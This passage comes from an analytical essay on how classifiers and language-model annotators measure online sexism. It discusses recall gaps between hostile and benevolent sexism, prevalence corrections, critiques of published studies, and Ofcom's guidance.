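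For Llama, the correlation was 0.59 with no assigned identity, 0.56 with gender, age and country, and 0.41 with gender alone. Gemini did slightly better with gender alone (0.62) than with no identity (0.61), and worse with the fuller profiles. Assigning an identity also failed to bring the models' answers closer to those of people with that identity. Llama's answers correlated with women's labels at 0.55 when it had no identity. When it gave half its answers as a female persona, those answers correlated with women's labels at 0.34.

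Both models matched women's labels slightly better than men's in most conditions. Each group had only three annotators per tweet, so chance disagreement among them also lowers the correlations. The prompt followed EXIST in counting reports and criticism of sexism as "yes", so the results concern EXIST's broad label and not sexist speech alone. Both models were small, and the instructions were in English even for Spanish tweets.

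Copies of one model also share its errors, so averaging their answers doesn't remove those errors. Using several different models may help less than hoped. When Khursheed and colleagues compared labels for the speakers' stance on women's representation, Claude agreed more closely with DeepSeek (kappa 0.78) than with the human labels (0.71). The two models may be right where the annotators were wrong, but they may also have learned the same mistakes from similar text.

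### Whether a sexism questionnaire can vet a model

Researchers who use human annotators can measure the annotators' own sexism with a questionnaire and check whether it affects the labels. Jung and colleagues, who gave the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory to 17 language models, show why such questionnaires don't work well for models.

The models' sexism scores did not predict sexist language in the reference letters the models wrote, although the scores were related to other measures in ways similar to those found in studies of people. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to score higher on a racism scale (correlation 0.47), and models that valued authority more scored higher on benevolent sexism (0.43). Jacobs and Wallach warn that this sort of convergent evidence can give a false sense of security.

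Reversing the order of the answer options affected some models far more than others. Qwen 2.5 7B kept the same answer only 19% of the time, compared with 91% for Qwen 2.5 14B. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. If so, a model could reject every item on the questionnaire and still write letters that describe female candidates as warm and male candidates as brilliant.

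The measure of sexism in the letters also has problems. It compares how often words from five lists appear in 24 letters about women and 24 about men. The list of "communal" words, which are supposed to mark stereotypes of women, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". "Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so otherwise identical letters would seem more communal when they were about women. The size of this error depends on how often a model uses pronouns. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the questionnaire and the letters are unrelated. It is also based on 16 models, because one could not follow the instructions for the letters.

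The study gives a good reason not to use a low score on the inventory as the basis for choosing a model to annotate text. But it doesn't show that models are bad annotators, since none of them labelled anyone else's text. A model that writes stereotyped letters might still apply a good codebook accurately. To find out, a team has to compare the model's labels with those of trained people, separately for each form of sexism, and repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model.

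## What the mismatch does to prevalence figures, research and moderation

A classifier's overall recall depends on the mix of forms of sexism in the texts, so comparing its results across forums, groups or years can be misleading when that mix differs.

### How a difference in kind becomes a difference in amount

Let h be the share of posts that are hostile and b the share that are benevolent, counting a post that is both as hostile. The classifier has recall r₁ for hostile posts and r₂ for benevolent ones, and it wrongly flags a share f of the posts that are not sexist. The share of all posts that it flags is then

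m = h × r₁ + b × r₂ + (1 − h − b) × f.

The two forums in the table are invented. In each, 20% of posts are sexist. The same classifier labels both, with a recall of 0.85 on the first and 0.35 on the second, and a false-alarm rate of 5% on both.

| Share of all posts | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 16% | 4% |
| Benevolent | 4% | 16% |
| Hostile and flagged | 13.6% | 3.4% |
| Benevolent and flagged | 1.4% | 5.6% |
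| Not sexist but flagged | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Measured rate of sexism | 19% | 13% |

A researcher who sees only the last row will conclude that forum A has nearly 50% more sexism than forum B. Forum A's figure is close to the truth only by luck, because the classifier misses sexist posts that make up 5% of the forum and wrongly flags another 4%, so the errors nearly cancel. Someone who checked only that total would not see either error.

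Even a researcher who knows all three error rates can't calculate the true rate of sexism from the measured rate without knowing the mix of hostile and benevolent posts. A measured rate of 13% could come from a forum where 10% of posts are sexist, all of them hostile, or from one where 27% are sexist, all of them benevolent. A measured rate of 19% is consistent with true rates from 17.5% to 47%. Because these ranges overlap, the forum with the lower measured rate could have the higher true rate.

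### The standard correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and many use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on automated checks of AI agents, writes it in terms of sensitivity, which is recall, and specificity, which is 1 − f. In the symbols used here, the estimated true rate is

p = (m − f)/(r − f),

where r is the classifier's overall recall.

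Suppose the researcher measured recall on a test set in which four-fifths of the sexist posts were hostile. Overall recall is then 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 0.75. The correction gives 0.14/0.70, or 20%, for forum A and 0.08/0.70, or 11%, for forum B. It widens the gap between the forums from six percentage points to nearly nine.

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on computer-generated drug molecules, shows that if two samples have the same recall (r) and false-alarm rate (f), the difference between their measured rates equals the true difference multiplied by (r − f). That condition fails here because the classifier's recall is 0.75 in forum A but only 0.45 in forum B, where most of the sexism is benevolent. At that lower recall, forum B's measured rate is also 20%.

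Researchers can estimate recall for each forum by hand-labelling a random sample of its posts. Alternatively, they can use a classifier that labels hostile and benevolent sexism separately, which gives two measured rates for the two unknowns. Both methods need enough benevolent posts to estimate recall, and the EDOS test set has too few, with only 18 backhanded compliments.

The correction also depends on the definition behind the human labels. In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic posts about cryptocurrency, a model classed 23.3% of posts as educational. The corrected figure was 19.5% when the researchers used the final agreed labels as the standard, 12.7% with the first annotator's labels and 24.0% with the second's. A corrected rate of sexism therefore estimates what the annotators would have found if they had read every post, and it excludes benevolent sexism if their codebook does.

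The formula also cannot recover what a classifier never detects. *Catching One in Five* describes a batch in which people confirmed 23 defects and the automated check reported none, so the corrected estimate was zero or less. If a classifier flags benevolently sexist posts no more often than harmless ones, its output cannot be used to estimate how many benevolently sexist posts there are.

### When sexism is rare

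Sexist posts rarely make up 20% of a forum. Dutta and Banducci cite earlier research finding that abuse of all kinds makes up between 0.001% and 1% of posts on mainstream platforms, and sexist abuse is only part of that. Zhang and colleagues count 17 cases of gender-based abuse in a representative sample of 45,000 items from Kenya. A classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of the other items would add about 2,250 false positives to those 17 cases, and one that wrongly flagged only 0.1% would still add about 45.

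At such rates, small errors in the estimate of f overwhelm the result. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the corrected rate turns negative whenever the measured rate is below the false-alarm rate. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, concludes that the corrected count is meaningless at a rate near one in a thousand unless specificity is almost perfect. It therefore applied the correction only to reports that had passed a first filter, 78% of which were real cases.

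That solution suits crash reports better than sexism, because a first filter based on telling words would again lose the politely worded posts.

### An estimate for Indian Twitter

*Violence against women on Twitter in India* (Dehingia, McAuley and colleagues, 2023) is one of the largest published studies of prevalence. It used a version of BERT to classify 30 million English tweets posted from India between 2018 and 2021, and the classifier flagged 1.6% as misogynistic.

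Dehingia and colleagues define misogyny as covering six forms: sexist abuse, sexual objectification, threats, assertions of women's inferiority, justification of violence against women, and dismissal of feminist efforts. None of these is benevolent sexism. They treat the list as supported because two coders who sorted the misogynistic tweets into the six forms found none that didn't fit. But the coders saw only tweets that others had already labelled misogynistic under the same definition, so a tweet about women's need for protection would probably have been excluded before it reached them.

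The 1.6% is a raw share of flagged tweets, and the published scores are not enough to correct it. The classifier's F1 was 0.84 on a test set drawn from 40,672 labelled tweets, of which 3,894 were misogynistic. The paper doesn't give precision and recall separately. If both were 0.84, the classifier would flag 957 of every 10,000 test tweets and be wrong about 153 of them, which is 1.7% of the harmless ones. At that false-alarm rate, it would flag more than 1.6% of a collection that contained no misogyny at all. (The paper elsewhere puts the misogynistic share at 8%, which would lower the false-alarm rate to 1.4%.)

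This doesn't mean that the tweets contained no misogyny. About 88% of the labelled tweets came from a search for abusive or gender-related words, so the harmless ones were unusually easy to mistake for misogyny, and false alarms were probably rarer in the full collection. But the estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate there. With a recall of 0.84, the true rate of misogyny is 1.8% if the false-alarm rate was 0.1%, 1.3% if it was 0.5%, and 0.7% if it was 1%. Separate results for the 5,000 labelled tweets that the team drew at random would help narrow this range.

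Dehingia and colleagues also report that misogyny increased during the pandemic. In their regression, the flagged share of tweets dropped by about 216 per 100,000 when India's first lockdown began, then rose by about 0.7 per 100,000 each day. By the end of 2021, that adds up to a rise of roughly 0.45 percentage points from the low. An equally small rise in the false-alarm rate could produce the same trend, as it might if people began to use abusive words more freely in general. The labelled tweets were all from 2018 to 2020, so the team had no check on the classifier's errors in 2021.

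The paper also reports that the number of misogynistic tweets immediately rose "by 30 times". The regression coefficient behind this statement is 30.85, or about 31 more flagged tweets a day. The average over the four years was more than 300 a day.

### Trends, slurs and changing manners

If forum A turned into forum B over ten years, the classifier's figures would show sexism falling by almost a third. A similar shift may have happened in the British Parliament. Khursheed and colleagues examined speeches on women's representation that Claude had flagged as sexist. The hostile share of these speeches fell from 60% in 1870–1899 to between 27% and 30% after 1929, while the benevolent share stayed between 74% and 83%. A classifier that detected only hostile sexism would have exaggerated the decline in sexism.

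Claude's recall was similarly low for both forms, so better detection of one is unlikely to explain the shift. But the validation sample had only 28 hostile speeches from the entire period, too few to check recall within each era. If hostility became more veiled after women got the vote, Claude may have missed more of it in later speeches.

Word lists are especially vulnerable to changes in how politely people write. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) used 1,300 misogynistic terms to track misogyny in The Red Pill, a forum that Reddit had restricted but not banned. The researchers read 100 posts containing at least one of the terms and judged 87 of them misogynistic. That is good precision, but the check doesn't measure how many misogynistic posts contain none of the terms. If members reacted to the restriction by dropping the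 slurs but keeping their opinions, the measured level of misogyny would fall.

Weaving, Alshaabi and colleagues (2023), in *Twitter misogyny associated with Hillary Clinton increased throughout the 2016 U.S. election*, also counted misogynistic words, and found 64,285 uses in tweets that mentioned Clinton between 2014 and 2017. As a share of all words in those tweets, they were falling before she announced her candidacy in April 2015, rose during the campaign and levelled off after the election. The researchers wanted to know whether people punish women who seek power, which is close to misogyny in Manne's sense. Slurs are a reasonable indicator of that, though the researchers acknowledge that their list doesn't capture less explicit forms. But a general increase in swearing during the campaign could produce the same trend, so it would help to count insults unrelated to gender in the same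 tweets.

The number of false alarms can also change over time. In Dutta and Banducci's labelled tweets to women MPs, April 2022 had 47 sexist tweets and 60 that opposed sexism, while May had one sexist tweet and two that opposed sexism. A classifier that flagged both kinds would make the April peak look more than twice as high as it was.

Classifier errors can also bias studies of what correlates with sexism. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) shows that Perspective, despite 92% accuracy on the researchers' data, produced a false link between a comment's toxicity and the number of likes it received. A sexism classifier could similarly distort comparisons between men and women. Women's scores on the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory are usually closer to men's for benevolent sexism than for hostile sexism. If men's and women's posts follow the same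 pattern, a classifier that detects mainly hostility will overstate how much more sexism men express.

### The case for a narrow definition

Platform moderators have good reasons to prefer a definition limited to abuse. They have to apply a rule thousands of times a day and justify each removal to the person who wrote the post. Users can also tell more easily which posts would break a rule against threats and slurs than which would break a rule against remarks that assume women are delicate.

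Abuse also directly harms identifiable people. Weaving and colleagues cite a 2017 BBC survey of 73 women in the British Parliament, in which nine out of ten had received online abuse and a third had considered leaving politics because of it. A platform with few moderators can reasonably prioritize threats to those women over chivalrous compliments.

Annotators may also agree more about abuse than about subtler sexism. *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content* (2024) says that explicit sexism is widely recognised as wrong, and notes that annotators often disagreed about the implicit categories in EDOS. Coders using Dehingia and colleagues' abuse-centred definition reached a kappa of 0.87. But the annotators of the parliamentary speeches agreed almost as little about hostile sexism as about benevolent sexism, so a narrow definition does not guarantee agreement.

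The most serious argument against deletion concerns freedom of speech. Many people believe, some for religious reasons, that men and women have different natural talents. If a platform deletes polite statements of this belief, others lose the chance to answer them. Such statements are also not hate speech on Richardson-Self's account.

These arguments concern what a platform should remove. Someone can accept all of them and still think that the polite statements are sexist and that researchers who study sexism should count them.

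### The case for a broad definition

The experiments on benevolent sexism suggest that subtle forms do harm, and a measure that leaves them out will tend to miss what an untrained reader misses. Dutta and colleagues observe that computational research has mostly treated sexism as a kind of hate speech and ignored the forms that involve no hate.

A remark that does little harm once may do more when people see it constantly. In its consultation on the safety of women and girls, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, says that misogynistic speech is often legal but can normalise harmful beliefs at scale. A platform can't tell whether it has this problem if its classifier detects nothing milder than abuse.

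Labelling a narrow tool "sexism" also misleads its users. The owner of forum B, who is told that 13% of posts are sexist, can't tell from that figure that the classifier misses about two-thirds of the most common kind of sexism. A more specific name such as "hostile sexism detector" would avoid this, provided the tool reliably detects what it names. Zhang and colleagues found that existing moderation models had poor recall for gender-based abuse in the three languages they studied and often missed its covert forms.

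A platform could take a broad classifier built for research and delete everything it flags, including polite opinions. Separate labels for each form of sexism reduce this risk, because the platform can then act on threats and count compliments without removing them. Researchers also need these separate labels to correct the measured rate. For measurement, a broad definition with separate labels therefore seems clearly better, but the arguments for narrow rules remain strong when flagged posts are removed.

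### Validity for a particular use

This division fits a long-standing view in educational and psychological testing. Messick held that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself. Michael Kane, another testing theorist, turned this idea into a procedure in which researchers write out each step from a score to a conclusion or decision, then look for evidence for each one.

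A classifier can easily be good enough for moderation but not for measuring how common sexism is. To justify removing posts, a platform has to show that the posts it flags usually break its rules, meaning that the classifier has high precision. Missing benevolent sexism doesn't weaken that case if the rules permit benevolent sexism. To report the rate of sexism on a forum, a researcher has to show that the classifier's errors are known and apply to that forum, and that its definition covers every form of sexism.

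Petrak and Krenn (2022), in *Misogyny classification of German newspaper forum comments*, built a classifier specifically for an Austrian newspaper's website, where only a third of commenters were women and sexist comments were an important reason other women stayed away. Seven of the eight annotators were experienced moderators. The annotation guidelines aimed to reflect the moderators' daily work and the newspaper's editorial policy, and Petrak and Krenn say the guidelines are not meant as an exact definition of sexism.

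To test whether the classifier could direct moderators to the right discussions, the moderators chose three discussions with many misogynistic comments and three without. The classifier flagged 23%, 17% and 27% of the comments in the first three, and 1%, 2% and 7% in the others. It separated the two groups perfectly, which would happen one time in 20 if it ranked the six discussions at random. It also produced many false alarms, often on comments about topics that misogynists like to raise. False alarms do little harm if a moderator then reads the discussion, but they would make 23% a poor estimate of the share of comments that are misogynistic.

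Researchers often reuse tools for purposes further from the original one. Bertani, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *The Radicalization Pipeline*, studied how 195 active members of a Reddit forum for incels changed after they joined. The study is subtitled as an analysis of online misogyny, but its two main measures are Perspective's toxicity score and a general hate speech label from the HateBERT model. Toxicity rose in both posts and comments, while the share of hate speech rose in posts but fell in comments, so the two scores can't simply be measuring the same thing.

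The results support the claim that members became ruder, including on forums about work and entertainment. They are weaker evidence that members became more misogynistic there, because neither score distinguishes contempt for women from other hostility. Bertani and colleagues also tracked incel slang, which is a closer measure of misogyny. Scoring the same comments with a validated measure of hostile sexism would test their conclusion more directly.

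A validation test can also be too easy for the intended use. *A Holistic Indicator of Polarization to Measure Online Sexism* (2024) checks its "sexism metric" by adding more and more misogynistic comments to a set of neutral ones. The metric's correlation with the share of misogynistic comments was above 97%. But a count of swear words would probably also rise steadily in such a test, since misogynistic comments contain more of them. The result supports using the metric to compare amounts of open misogyny in similar collections, but it doesn't show how the metric responds to benevolent sexism.

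When validity is judged by use, developers have to state the use in advance and provide evidence that the classifier suits it. Otherwise almost any classifier could count as valid, since almost every tool is good for something. Calling the output "sexism" is a claim about what the tool measures, and high precision on slurs doesn't support that claim.

### What Ofcom's guidance covers

The distinction between abuse and sexism also affects regulation. Ofcom's draft guidance of February 2025 on the safety of women and girls defined online misogyny as content that "actively encourages or cements misogynistic ideas or behaviours". A post saying that women are too delicate for politics could arguably meet this definition, because it reinforces a misogynistic idea and the definition doesn't require abuse.

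The final guidance, published that November, is narrower. It renamed the "online misogyny" category "misogynistic abuse and sexual violence", as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes. Ofcom's *Tech firms must up their game to tackle online harms* (2025) says the category includes content that "spreads hate or violence against women, or normalises sexual violence". The other three categories are pile-ons and coordinated harassment, stalking and coercive control, and image-based sexual abuse.

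The guidance therefore covers threats, hatred and much of what Manne calls misogyny, such as coordinated attacks on women in public life. Benevolent sexism and calm denials of discrimination don't appear in Ofcom's summary of the four categories. This scope is reasonable for online safety rules, but a company can't claim to have dealt with sexism just because it follows the guidance.

The charity Glitch, in *Protecting Women and Girls’ Online*, wants companies to pay more attention to nuance and context when they identify misogyny, including misogyny aimed at Black women. It accepts that categorising abuse is always difficult.

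Ofcom suggests several responses other than deletion, and a classifier might be accurate enough for some of them but not others. A company can ask users to reconsider a post before they publish it, which delays a wrongly flagged user by a few seconds. It can also temporarily suspend repeat offenders or stop paying for videos that promote misogynistic abuse, but false alarms then do more damage.

These measures go beyond companies' legal duties. Ofcom plans to report in summer 2027 on each company's progress. If a company cites a fall in flagged posts as progress, Ofcom will need to know whether the classifier's recall stayed the same, because users who learn which words trigger a warning can stop using them without changing what they say about women.
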